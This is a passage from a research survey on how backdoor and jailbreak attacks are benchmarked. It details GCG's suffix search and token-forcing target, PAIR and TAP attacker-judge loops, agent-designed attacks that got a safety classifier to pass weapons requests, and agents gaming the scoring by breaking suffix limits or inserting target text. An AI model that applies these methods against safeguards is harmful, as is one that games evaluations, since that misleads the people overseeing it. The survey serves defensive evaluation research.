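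The newer triggers were harder to remove on CIFAR-100. NAD and PDB could cut the attack success rate (ASR) of simple triggers to 1% or less while keeping 60–70% accuracy. Metasift and another defence lowered the ASR of Narcissus only by ruining the classifier. The best compromise against Narcissus left an ASR of 22% with 53% accuracy. Narcissus also evaded the detectors, which caught successful BadNets attacks.

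This comparison is possible only on CIFAR-100, because AdvDoor and Narcissus barely worked on the other two datasets even with no defence. The table gives the range of ASRs across the four architectures, in per cent, for undefended models.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (2017) | 100 | 97–99 | 80–83 |
| Blended (2017) | 100 | 37–99 | 85–91 |
| WaNet (2021) | 54–100 | 34–48 | 48–68 |
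| AdvDoor (2021) | 3–6 | 96–100 | 0–0.1 |
| Narcissus (2023) | 0.1–0.2 | 47–84 | 0.2–1.7 |

BadNets is the only attack here that reached about 80% in every test. Narcissus fell short partly because a clean-label attacker can alter only images of the target class, and one class in ImageNet-1K is about 0.1% of the data, well below the lowest poisoning rate in the other tests. A specialist could probably get better results from the newer attacks, but an author who wants an attack that works the first time has a good reason to choose BadNets. This directly supports reproducibility as a cause of the continued use of early attacks.

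It also complicates the idea that the later attacks are stronger, because they can be much harder to remove from a model but also much harder to implant.

Some defences failed even against BadNets, the easy attack. With incompatibility clustering, which filters the training data, BadNets still had an attack success rate of 93.8% on CIFAR-100, barely below the rate with no defence. Abad and colleagues conclude that a defence that handles hard attacks may not handle simple ones, and they recommend testing against both. However, they ran every defence with its default settings, which they say probably made some look worse than they are.

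Raising the poisoning rate can matter as much as using a newer trigger. After Metasift was applied on CIFAR-100, the attack success rate, averaged over the attacks, rose from 8% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% to 68% at 20%.

### BackdoorBench

*BackdoorBench* introduced a shared toolkit for backdoor researchers in 2022. The paper said that evaluations were often not thorough, partly because existing methods were hard to implement and reproduce. The extended *BackdoorBench* (2024) offers 20 attacks and 32 defences and reports 11,492 pairings of the two.

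The toolkit made wider testing much easier. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) used it to compare 16 defences against eight attacks in 122,236 experiments. The paper dropped a ninth attack, LIRA (2021), because it performed poorly in the first trials. *PSBD* (2024), a paper on a detection method, took some of its poisoned data ready-made from BackdoorBench, with the explanation that "we lack the corresponding knowledge about backdoor attacks".

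Reliance on one toolkit also spreads its mistakes. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, found one in BackdoorBench's settings for WaNet, the input-aware attack and BPP. Training normally ends with smaller and smaller updates, which let the model settle. The original code for these attacks trains for 600 to 1,000 passes through the data and first shrinks the updates after 100. BackdoorBench cut training to 100 passes but kept the schedule, so the updates never shrink. With a corrected schedule, the WaNet model's clean accuracy rose from 90.05% to 92.69%, and the backdoor took hold in all 11 runs instead of 8.

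Some defences seem not to reduce accuracy when tested on an under-trained model, because any defence that trains the model further also makes up for the missing training. The paper on CGD, a 2025 defence, reported that CGD raised the WaNet model's accuracy by 3.4 points. When Xu and colleagues ran CGD on a practically clean model trained with the same faulty schedule, accuracy rose by 2.43 points. With the corrected schedule, it fell by 0.41 points. Of the 48 defence papers they read that cite BackdoorBench, 13 reused its poisoned models, and none of the 48 mentioned the problem.

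The faulty schedule did not make WaNet easier to remove. Three simple repairs (fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD) reduced the attack success rate to 5% or less in 21 of 24 cases with the faulty schedule and in all 33 with the corrected one.

The same experiments show that testing on BadNets alone can be misleading. With BackdoorBench's standard settings, those three repairs removed BadNets in all 33 cases but succeeded in only 1 of 69 against four other attacks. Three of the four date from 2020 to 2022, but the other, Blended, dates from 2017, as BadNets does, so an author could have discovered the weakness of these repairs by testing a second attack from that year.

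A low ASR after repair may also be less reassuring than it looks, because testers usually measure it by replaying the original trigger. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* found that the original backdoors still exist in models after post-training defences. Song, Song and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* as a limit on what a low ASR can prove. Both they and Xu and colleagues draw on the 183-paper survey without disputing its counts.

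### What the count says about causes

The 80% figure for public code covers the defences. Other researchers can usually obtain a defence and attack it again, but the figure doesn't show whether the defence's authors could obtain newer attacks. Other evidence suggests that they often could. BackdoorBench has included WaNet and the input-aware attack since 2022. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tested its defence on ten attacks, from BadNets to one published in 2025, using the code released for each. Missing code is therefore a poor explanation for why a 2024 defence paper tests nothing newer than BadNets and Blended.

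Faulty code is a better reason for using older attacks. *BackFed*, a benchmark for federated learning (in which many parties train one model together), reviewed the official code of several attacks and found bugs that inflated their reported performance. A researcher who tries such an attack and can't reproduce its results may well go back to an older one.

Compute limits explain the use of small datasets better than they explain the use of old attacks. Every backdoor attack, including BadNets, requires the tester to train a poisoned model, so replacing one attack with another need not add much compute. The exception is an attack like WaNet at its original training length, which needs at least six times as many passes through the data as BackdoorBench's standard run. Moving to ImageNet-1K adds much more compute. The runs by Abad and colleagues averaged about an hour and a half, and many of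 the ImageNet-1K runs hit time limits of 10 or 24 hours.

Habit probably matters too. The five defences that authors most often use for comparison are also no newer than 2021, and repeating the attacks from those papers is the simplest way to get comparable figures. Yet as early as 2020, *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* argued that a defence is incomplete unless it deals with the broadest possible class of attacks. Abad and colleagues partly blame pressure to publish quickly, but their spreadsheet does not record why authors chose their attacks.

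## GCG and its successors compared at equal compute

Attacks on chat models need far more compute than attacks on image classifiers, so limited compute is a more plausible reason for weak tests of chat models. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) appeared in July 2023, and *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (October 2026) still presents it as a representative attack of its kind. If limited compute keeps testers using GCG, later attacks should be stronger but need more compute. Some later attacks do beat GCG at equal compute, but most of those in the largest comparison do not.

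### How GCG searches

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG. The attack leaves the user's request unchanged and adds a suffix of 20 tokens (the words and word fragments a language model reads). The suffix usually looks like gibberish.

The search needs a number to reduce. GCG uses the probability that the model will begin its answer with a fixed target phrase, "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. For a request q, a suffix s and a target y of M tokens, the loss is

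L(s) = −log p(y | q, s) = −Σ log p(yₘ | q, s, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the M tokens of the target. If the model gives the target a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6, and if the model is certain to produce it, the loss is 0. This is known as a token-forcing loss. Zou and colleagues found that a model that starts by agreeing tends to go on and give the harmful answer.

Unlike pixel values, tokens cannot change by tiny amounts. GCG therefore writes each suffix position as a one-hot list, with one entry for every token in the vocabulary: a 1 for the current token and 0 for all the others. The gradient of the loss with respect to this list gives a rough estimate of which replacements would help. The estimate is unreliable, because swapping a token is a large jump, so GCG uses it only to draw up a shortlist. Each step works like this:

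1. Compute the gradient at all 20 positions and shortlist the 256 most promising replacements for each.
2. Pick 512 swaps at random from the shortlists, each changing a single token.
3. Run the model on all 512 altered suffixes and measure the actual loss of each.
4. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss and start again.

Always taking the best candidate is what makes the search greedy. The standard run has 500 steps.

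Small changes to such a search can matter a lot. AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, is almost the same as GCG, but it chooses one position in advance and considers swaps only there. With equal numbers of candidates and steps, AutoPrompt made Llama 2 7B, an open chat model from Meta, produce 3% of a set of harmful strings word for word, while GCG made it produce 57%.

### What a run costs

Nearly all the cost is in measuring the candidates. A run of 500 steps with 512 candidates takes 256,000 forward passes, each of which runs the model once over the text. A common estimate is two arithmetic operations (FLOPs) per parameter per token. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a text of about 100 tokens, that gives

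256,000 × 2 × (7 × 10⁹) × 100 ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs

The 500 gradient calculations add less than 1%. One modern accelerator, assumed to perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, completes a run in about 15 minutes and 200 requests in about 50 hours. At a rental price of $3 an hour, the whole test costs about $150.

The estimate assumes that the attack never stops early, that the software recomputes the unchanged part of the prompt every time, and that it keeps the chip busy. Published run times fall on both sides of the estimate. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) reports about 1.3 seconds per GCG step on an Nvidia H100, or 11 minutes for 500 steps. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports 9.2 seconds per step on an older A100, or 77 minutes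 for the same number of steps. The second paper counted only 202 trillion operations per step, less than a third of what the estimate implies, so its runs were slow because of the chip and the software.

Testing one defence on one small model therefore takes between a day and a half and eleven days on a single accelerator, which is manageable for a university group. But the time grows in proportion to the size of the model and the number of defences, so testing ten defences on a 70-billion-parameter model would take 5,000 hours at the estimated speed, or about seven months.

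### What the successors change

Most white-box successors keep the basic loop and change one part of it:

- I-GCG, by Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, can swap several tokens in one step, uses a more explicit target phrase, and starts from a suffix that worked on an easier request.
- MAC smooths the gradient over recent steps.
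- TAO favours replacements that point in the same direction as the gradient, and its loss also pushes down the probability of a refusal.
- Probe Sampling, by Zhao and colleagues, uses a small model to discard most of the candidates before the large model has to measure them.
- ADC starts with blends of many tokens and gradually forces each blend towards a single one.
- REINFORCE-GCG, by Geisler and colleagues, replaces the fixed target phrase with a judge's score for the answers the model actually gives.

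The papers introducing GCG's successors report large gains. Probe Sampling cut the time per step on Llama 2 7B from 9.2 to 2.6 seconds and raised the attack success rate from 69% to 81%, where any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. Jia and colleagues reported success rates of nearly 100% on all four models they attacked. They ran the older attacks with the settings from the original papers, a common practice that does not show how much better those attacks would do after tuning.

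REINFORCE-GCG addresses a flaw in GCG's objective. In one run on Google's Gemma 1.1 7B, GCG found a suffix that gave the target phrase a probability above 60%, which is nearly ideal under that objective, but the model then completed the answer harmlessly. Jia and colleagues had made the target phrase more explicit because they noticed the same problem. Geisler and colleagues also tried choosing swaps entirely at random and using their judge-based score to pick the best one. Even this beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin on Llama 3 8B, so the objective seems to matter more than the gradient.

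The full method raised the ASR on Llama 3 8B from 35% to 73%. On a version with circuit breakers, a 2024 defence that trains a model to break off harmful answers, the ASR rose from 2% to 23%. It reached 50% when the attack started from the undefended model's harmful answers, but this figure covers only requests on which that model had already failed. The same judge guided the attack and scored the results, which may have favoured REINFORCE-GCG, although Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic errors in a random sample of answers.

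### Thirty-three attacks on one budget

*Claudini* (2026) compared 33 attacks at the same compute budget of 10¹⁷ FLOPs. Each attack had to find a 15-token suffix that would make a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. Random targets carry no meaning, so an attack can succeed only by searching well. Because the texts were so short, the budget allows a little more than GCG's usual 500 steps on a 7-billion-parameter model.

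The researchers first ran every attack with default settings on five open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They then tuned the 25 best for 100 trials each with Optuna, a program that searches for good settings. The table shows the average loss for a selection of attacks, where lower is better. It uses the names in *Claudini*, where I-GCG is the attack by Li and colleagues, which changes how the gradient passes back through the model. The I-GCG of Jia and colleagues appears as MC-GCG.

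| Attack | Year | Default settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG (LSGM version) | 2024 | 3.23 | 2.97 |
| TAO | 2026 | 3.26 | 3.46 |
| I-GCG | 2024 | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| MAC | 2024 | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| MC-GCG | 2024 | 3.88 | 3.20 |
| Probe Sampling | 2024 | 4.10 | not tuned |
| GCG | 2023 | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| ADC | 2024 | 4.47 | 6.03 |
| MAGIC | 2024 | 5.18 | 4.56 |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 2025 | about 16 | not reported |

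With default settings, GCG ranks eighth of the 33 entries. Of the 26 entries from 2024 or later, 19 rank below GCG, though two of them trail it by less than 0.05. One of the 19 is MAGIC, which *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) had presented as an improvement on GCG in both performance and efficiency.

Tuning alone took GCG from 4.43 to 3.26, level with TAO and almost level with the best untuned successor. A researcher who compares a new attack with default GCG may therefore credit the new algorithm with a gain that tuning GCG would also have produced. The best successor still did better than GCG when both were tuned, reaching 2.51. A hundred tuning trials on one target, at the full budget, would take only about seven hours on the accelerator assumed above.

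Results varied widely around these averages. On Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, GCG's loss was 7.62 and I-GCG's was 4.04, but on Gemma 2 2B GCG was slightly ahead, with 1.78 against 2.05. The researchers tuned every attack only on the Qwen model, which may explain why tuning made ADC worse overall. The task was so hard that even the leading untuned attacks usually failed to force the exact text. A loss of 3.23 corresponds to a probability of at most 4% for the whole target.

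The biggest limitation is that *Claudini* deliberately removed the parts that help only with jailbreaks, such as judges, handwritten templates and special treatment of the word "Sure". This put REINFORCE-GCG at a particular disadvantage. Its judge's score was replaced with the share of tokens that matched the target, which provides almost no signal when the model rarely produces a matching token. *Claudini* warns that a poorly ranked attack is not necessarily weak. The ranking is good evidence about search algorithms but not about which attack would jailbreak the most models.

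### Attacks that AI agents designed

*Claudini* mainly tested whether AI agents could invent better attacks. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the code and results of existing attacks and a script that scored new ones. In each round, the agent read the earlier results, wrote a new algorithm to search for suffixes, ran it and checked the score.

On the random-token task, the two best agent-designed attacks had an average loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best of the tuned human-designed attacks. But on Llama 2 7B, both did slightly worse than GCG with default settings.

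Two further tests used more realistic goals. In one, the target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that labels messages as safe or unsafe, and the attack had to get it to label a dangerous request as safe. The agent developed its attacks on a single request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best existing attack, I-GCG, succeeded on 48% of the 40, while two independent agent runs produced attacks that succeeded on 75% and 80%. *Claudini* mentions no tuning of the older attacks for this test, so part of the gap may come from their settings.

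The other test is fairer because it included tuned versions of the older attacks. The target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the material it reads. The attacker wanted it to output one particular word instead of doing what the user asked. The best older attack succeeded in 41 of 50 cases, and the best agent-designed attacks succeeded in all 50. The agents had developed these attacks on random tokens, using smaller and unrelated models.

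The agents depended heavily on the existing literature. Opus 4.6 reached a best loss of 2.12 on the Qwen model's training targets when it started with GCG alone and 0.12 when it had the full library. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the figures were 6.03 and 1.06. In the GCG-only run, Opus also went online and found Probe Sampling. Most of the progress came from combining published ideas and adjusting settings. The strongest line of attacks combined the gradient change from I-GCG with ADC, which ranks below GCG on its own, so a successor that loses to GCG can still contain a useful idea.

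The agents also cheated. Late in one run, Claude began lengthening the suffix beyond the limit, trying many random starting points and reusing its best earlier suffix. This lowered the training loss but didn't help on new targets. GPT-5.5 noticed that it could place the target text in the input. Using agents this way requires held-out tests and someone to read the code.

*Claudini* proposes that attacks of this kind should be the minimum test for any new defence. Running 100 experiments on five targets, with the full budget for each target, would take about 35 hours on the assumed accelerator, not counting the agent's own usage. Running GCG on 200 requests would take longer.

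The proposal has some problems, though. *Claudini* describes the method as an automated form of adaptive attack, but only the safeguard attacks were adapted to their target. The success against Meta-SecAlign came from better general-purpose search. The method also needs the model's weights, so a closed model's developers can use it but outside testers can't. Two agent runs on the same problem produced quite different algorithms. AutoAttack's fixed settings keep authors from weakening the test, but an author who is told to run an agent can still stop it early. Releasing the discovered attacks as a fixed set, as the *Claudini* team has done, would help with this, but any fixed set will become outdated.

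### Real requests and the n-gram threat model

In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) compared five attacks on ten open models, leaving in the attacks' jailbreak-specific parts. They used 300 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and counted all the operations each attack used, including those of any helper model or judge.

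PRS, a 2024 attack, clearly performed best, with an average ASR of 89%, compared with 28% for GCG and 13% for the black-box attack PAIR. Its inventors include Francesco Croce, one of the two developers of AutoAttack. PRS puts the request inside a handwritten template, makes random changes to a suffix and keeps the ones that make an agreeable answer more likely. It uses no gradients. Against Llama 2 7B, the median PRS run took 3.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, about a tenth of the estimate for a full GCG run.

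In *Claudini*, PRS ranks 27th, far below GCG. The two results are compatible, because *Claudini* removed the template and the prepared starting suffix, and PRS seems to get its strength from these rather than from its search. Boreiko and colleagues point out that the operation count excludes the work of preparing the template and suffix, and that developers can train new models to resist a known template.

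The paper's other aim was to give language something like the ε that limits attacks on images. GCG's gibberish is easy to spot, so the proposed threat model allows only text that looks reasonably ordinary. To measure this, Boreiko and colleagues counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. From the counts they estimated P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁), the probability of a token given the one before it. For any eight tokens in a row, the perplexity is

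PPL = (∏ 1 / P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁))^(1/7)

where the product runs over the seven neighbouring pairs. A prompt is allowed if the perplexity stays below 38,276 in every stretch of eight tokens. In other words, the probabilities of the seven pairs must average more than about 1 in 38,000, using a geometric mean. The researchers chose this limit so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass.

Used as a filter, the rule cut the ASR of unmodified GCG and PRS to 3% or less on every model. The researchers then adapted GCG simply by restricting it to swaps that pass the filter, and its average ASR recovered to 24%. Adapting PRS took several attempts and some advice from its inventors, but its ASR recovered to 82%. A tester who ran only the unmodified attacks would have concluded that the filter stopped nearly all of them.

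The same experiments show that a defense can look robust just because attacking it takes a lot of compute. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) had tested a filter that measures perplexity with the chat model itself. The paper used GCG with default settings, and according to Boreiko and colleagues, its attacks adapted to the filter had little success even on a weakly protected model. Against Llama 2 7B, adapted PRS succeeded on 62% of a smaller set of 50 requests with either filter, but the median compute was 5.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs with the pair-counting filter and 2.3 × 10¹⁷ with the model-based one. A tester who stopped at 10¹⁷ FLOPs would probably have concluded that the model-based filter was much safer, although it only lengthened the attack from about two minutes to about ten.

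### GCG on newer and larger models

GCG has become a worse test as models have changed. The table gives the attack success rates, in per cent, that Boreiko and colleagues measured on Meta's models without a filter.

| Model | GCG | PRS | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 36 | 82 | 4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 28 | 96 | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9 | 95 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 97 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | 95 | 2 |
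| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 94 | 15 |

Llama 3.1 8B appears much more robust than Llama 2 7B when attacked with GCG, but less robust when attacked with PRS. The PRS result is more credible because a successful attack proves that a weakness exists. An old attack can therefore rank models in the wrong order, as well as make them all look somewhat too safe.

Boreiko and colleagues suspect that Meta trained its newer models to resist gibberish. Geisler and colleagues predict that developers are likely to fix the behaviour GCG's target phrase exploits before other behaviours, because the phrase is so popular. If so, GCG's wide use makes it a less useful test.

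The evidence that GCG fails on larger models is weaker. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, reported an ASR of 62.6% on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, 39.9% on one with 1 billion and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, with GPT-4o as the judge. They concluded that larger models are harder to attack this way. But the three models come from different developers, and each run used only 200 steps of 100 candidates, or 20,000 forward passes, which is 8% of a standard run. Larger models may need a larger budget. In the table above, GCG also did far better on the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 than on the 1-billion one, the opposite of what size alone would predict.

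### When compute explains the choice

Compute affects how thoroughly people run GCG. Tan and colleagues say they used small batches and short runs to keep the work feasible. Geisler and colleagues cut their requests from 200 to 50 for some comparisons because of their budget. Compute is also a good reason to avoid REINFORCE-GCG, which takes up to 13.2 seconds per step. At that speed, running 500 steps on each of 200 requests would take 15 days, compared with a day and a half for GCG on the same chip.

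Testers who are short of compute have more reason than others to switch from GCG to some of its successors. The seven entries that beat GCG in *Claudini* used the same compute budget. Probe Sampling is designed to save computation, and PRS needs less computation than GCG and breaks more models.

Lack of access to a model can rule out an attack at any compute budget. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) tested its defence against Jia and colleagues' I-GCG on open models, but could not use the attack on GPT-4 because it needs gradients, which OpenAI does not provide. GCG needs gradients too, so this constraint is a reason to use black-box attacks on closed models, but not to choose GCG over its successors.

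At least one paper kept to plain GCG for a stated reason unrelated to compute. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) used GCG to work out what input had produced a given output, and its runs took about 490,700 forward passes, nearly twice the standard number. It said the variants "are specific to jailbreaking", citing I-GCG and Probe Sampling as examples. Yet Zhao and colleagues had already used Probe Sampling to speed up prompt searches for ordinary tasks such as judging a sentence's sentiment. When *Claudini* later tested both variants on random tokens, with no jailbreak involved, both did better than GCG.

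## From published jailbreak papers to attacks that run

Some testers may keep using an early attack because a later one exists only as a paper. This is now a much weaker explanation for jailbreaks, because AI agents can rebuild recent black-box attacks in about half an hour each, and they reproduce the later ones about as closely as the early ones. But papers still report such different success rates for the same attack on the same model that the figures are hard to compare. This applies to GCG and PAIR as much as to newer attacks.

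### How PAIR and TAP search

PAIR and TAP are the usual choices when a tester can't see a model's weights. Each uses three language models: an attacker model writes prompts, the target answers them, and a judge scores the answers. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced PAIR, which works in streams. One stream runs like this:

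1. The attacker model receives the forbidden request and writes a prompt meant to get it answered.
2. The target answers that prompt without seeing any earlier attempts.
3. The judge decides whether the answer is a jailbreak, and if it is, the search stops.
4. Otherwise the attacker model receives the prompt, the answer and the verdict, notes what to improve, and writes a new prompt.

PAIR runs 30 streams of up to three rounds, so it sends the target at most 90 queries. Chao and colleagues chose many short streams because most successes came in the first or second round. The attacker model began to repeat itself in very long streams. On Vicuna-13B, an open model, PAIR took 34 seconds and about three cents to find a jailbreak, while GCG took 1.8 hours on an A100. PAIR broke 88% of requests on Vicuna and 48% on GPT-4, but only 4% on Llama 2 7B.

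*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAP, which turns PAIR's stream of prompts into a tree. In each round, the attacker model writes four variants of every remaining prompt. The judge discards variants that have drifted from the original request, and the target answers the rest. If no answer gets the top score, TAP keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts and branches again, for up to ten rounds. With one variant per prompt and nothing discarded, TAP is the same as a single PAIR stream.

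On GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of 50 requests with an average of 29 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 60% with an average of 40. Mehrotra and colleagues also tested TAP on GPT-4 Turbo with parts of it removed. The full attack succeeded on 84% of requests. Without branching, the success rate fell to 48%, even with 40 repeats. Without the off-topic check, it fell to 72% and the attack needed more than twice as many queries.

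TAP's lead over PAIR is more convincing on some models than on others. On Llama 2, PAIR always failed and used exactly 60 queries per request, so 60 was apparently its limit in this comparison. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP averaged 116 queries, and some of its lead (60% against 24%) may come from the extra tries. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) found PAIR ahead of TAP, though with a very small set of prompts.

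### Rebuilding thirty attacks

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns a jailbreak paper into code for a shared framework. A planner agent reads the paper and writes a specification, including the prompts and default settings. A coder agent implements it. An auditor agent then compares the code with the specification line by line and returns the code to the coder if anything is missing or different. The system then runs the attack under the conditions in the paper, and if the ASR is more than 10 points below the paper's, another agent gets one chance to find the fault.

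The team rebuilt 30 attacks from 2023 to 2025, or 26 if variants of the same attack count once. The agents took 28.2 minutes per attack on average and 96 minutes at most. The rebuilt attacks' ASRs were on average 0.26 points above the published ones, but this average makes the match look closer than it was, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Individual results ranged from 16 points too low to 20 points too high, and the mean absolute gap was 5.7 points. (Three of the listed gaps don't match the listed success rates. Recalculating them gives 5.9.)

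A rebuilt attack that scores above the published figure isn't necessarily a more faithful copy. The one that scored 20 points too high had stronger retries than the original. Fang and colleagues also compared four rebuilt attacks with the original code by hand and found small differences in three, none of which changed the core method.

Reproductions of early attacks came no closer to the published results than reproductions of later ones. In the recalculated figures, the mean absolute gap is 6.0 points for the four attacks from 2023 and 5.9 points for the 26 later ones. PAIR came within 2 points of its published result, while TAP fell 8 points short. Four attacks are too few for a firm conclusion, but the figures don't support the idea that testers use early attacks because the published results are easier to repeat.

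The choice of papers may have helped the system. Fang and colleagues included only papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, two standard sets of harmful requests. Researchers who use standard sets may also describe their methods more clearly, so attacks from other papers could be harder to rebuild. The study also left out white-box attacks, including GCG and its successors.

The quality of the agents matters too. When the team replaced the planner's model with Kimi K2.5, an open model, the ASR of one complex attack fell from 100% to 46%. With no planner, it was 94%. So a poor result from an automatically rebuilt attack may reflect a bad rebuild rather than a weak attack.

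### What missing code costs

Of the 30 attacks, 22 had usable official code, so missing code can't explain why testers ignore them. The agents rebuilt the other eight from the papers' text alone. Those eight averaged 4.5 percentage points below their published attack success rates, with the worst 11.8 points below, while the 22 with code averaged 2 points above.

Fang and colleagues also rebuilt five attacks twice, once with the official code and once without. Mean ASR was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. About four fifths of the gain came from a multi-turn attack, which gained 48.6 points, and an attack that obfuscates the request, which gained 34.8. The other three gained between 5 and 10 points each. The five included the attacks that had most exceeded their published results, so the average probably overstates how much code usually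 helps.

The code mostly supplied small details, such as default settings and output formats, but these are still a reason to prefer an attack with public code. Without them, a tester working only from a paper may build a weak version of a strong attack and wrongly conclude that the older attack was better.

### Old attacks on newer models

Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using one dataset and GPT-4o as the judge. On OpenAI's GPT-5.1, TAP had an ASR of 0%, as did DeepInception, a 2023 attack that wraps the request in fiction. An obfuscation attack from October 2025 had an ASR of 94%. A developer who tested GPT-5.1 only with TAP could have reported an ASR of 0%, even though another published attack almost always works on the model.

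TAP had scored 94% on GPT-4o in its own paper and 86% when rebuilt. The 0% may be partly due to the model that wrote TAP's prompts. Fang and colleagues matched each attack's settings to its paper, and Mehrotra and colleagues had used Vicuna-13B, a small model from 2023. The same search might do better with a stronger attacker model.

Newer attacks aren't always stronger, either. Six of the 30 attacks scored 0% on GPT-5.1, and at least one of them dates from 2025, while an attack from 2024 scored 78%. The best attack also depends on the model. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fully resisted 15 of the 30 attacks, including the one that scored 94% on GPT-5.1. A different obfuscation attack broke it 82% of the time. No single newer attack could replace TAP as a standard test, and Fang and colleagues recommend a small but varied set.

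The reported results also differ by type of search. On GPT-5.1, attacks that sample many variants averaged 50.9%, while attacks that learn from the target's answers, such as PAIR and TAP, averaged 26.8%. On GPT-4, the second group did better. The first group has only five attacks, however, and two of them, which scored 94% and 90% on GPT-5.1, are variants of the same attack. Without those two, the group's average would be about 24%, so its lead depends on one successful idea.

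Testing on older models makes it hard to see that an attack is outdated. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, each of the 30 attacks had a success rate of at least 50%. Even in the papers from late 2025, the newest OpenAI model in the main results was usually GPT-4o, which came out in 2024.

### One attack, one model, many results

Published results for familiar attacks are inconsistent, which weakens the case for continuing to use them. GCG on Llama 2 7B is the best test of this because so many papers report it. *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) lists published ASRs of 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. *PAL* (2024) points out that the original GCG paper alone contains two figures, 88% for a single suffix optimised over many requests and 56% for a separate suffix for each request.

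Other papers widen the range. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports 91%, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports three different figures from three ways of judging the attack.

| Source of the figure | ASR of GCG on Llama 2 7B (%) | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | 91 | 100 requests, every intermediate suffix tried |
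| Zou and colleagues | 88 | One suffix for many requests |
| Zou and colleagues | 56 | One suffix per request |
| PAIR paper, as cited by Mehrotra and colleagues | 54 | 50 requests, GPT-4 as judge |
| Boreiko and colleagues | 36 | 300 requests |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 34, 18 or 4 | 50 requests, three ways of judging |
| PAIR paper, version of July 2024 | 2 | 100 requests, Llama Guard as judge |

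The PAIR paper's two figures are the strangest, with GCG's success rate falling from 54% to 2% between versions. Chao and colleagues had changed both the requests and the judge. In their comparison with human labels on 100 answers, Llama Guard missed 47% of real jailbreaks and GPT-4 missed 7%, but they chose Llama Guard because it raised few false alarms and anyone can run it. Missing about half the jailbreaks could cut 54% to about 30%, but not to 2%. The new requests don't explain the drop either, because GCG also did badly on requests from AdvBench, the source of the original 50. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) breaks down JailbreakBench's results by the origin of the requests, and GCG succeeded on only 6% of those from AdvBench. Some other setting probably caused most of the drop.

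### Where the spread comes from

Small software errors can make an attack weaker. Llama 2 starts every answer with a whitespace token. If the tester leaves this token out of GCG's target phrase, GCG has to find a prompt that makes the model start its answer in an unusual way. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG for 250 steps and got an ASR of 91% with the token and 63% without it. The mistake produces no error message, and the token isn't visible in the printed text. *PAL* similarly reports that adjusting the target phrase to Llama 2's output format raised GCG's ASR from 56% to 76%.

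Other bugs make an attack look stronger than it is. Beyer and colleagues found that two widely used implementations, nanoGCG and the one in HarmBench, often fail to filter out token sequences that no user could produce by typing, because the tokenizer would split the typed text differently. On Llama 3.1 8B, reasonable choices of filter, chat template and numerical precision gave attack success rates from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the system prompt gave 47%.

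The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested PAIR on Llama 2 and found an 88% success rate when they counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The rate was 60% with a trained classifier and 8% with a Qwen3 model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. Tan and colleagues found that checking only how an answer begins greatly overstates GCG's success.

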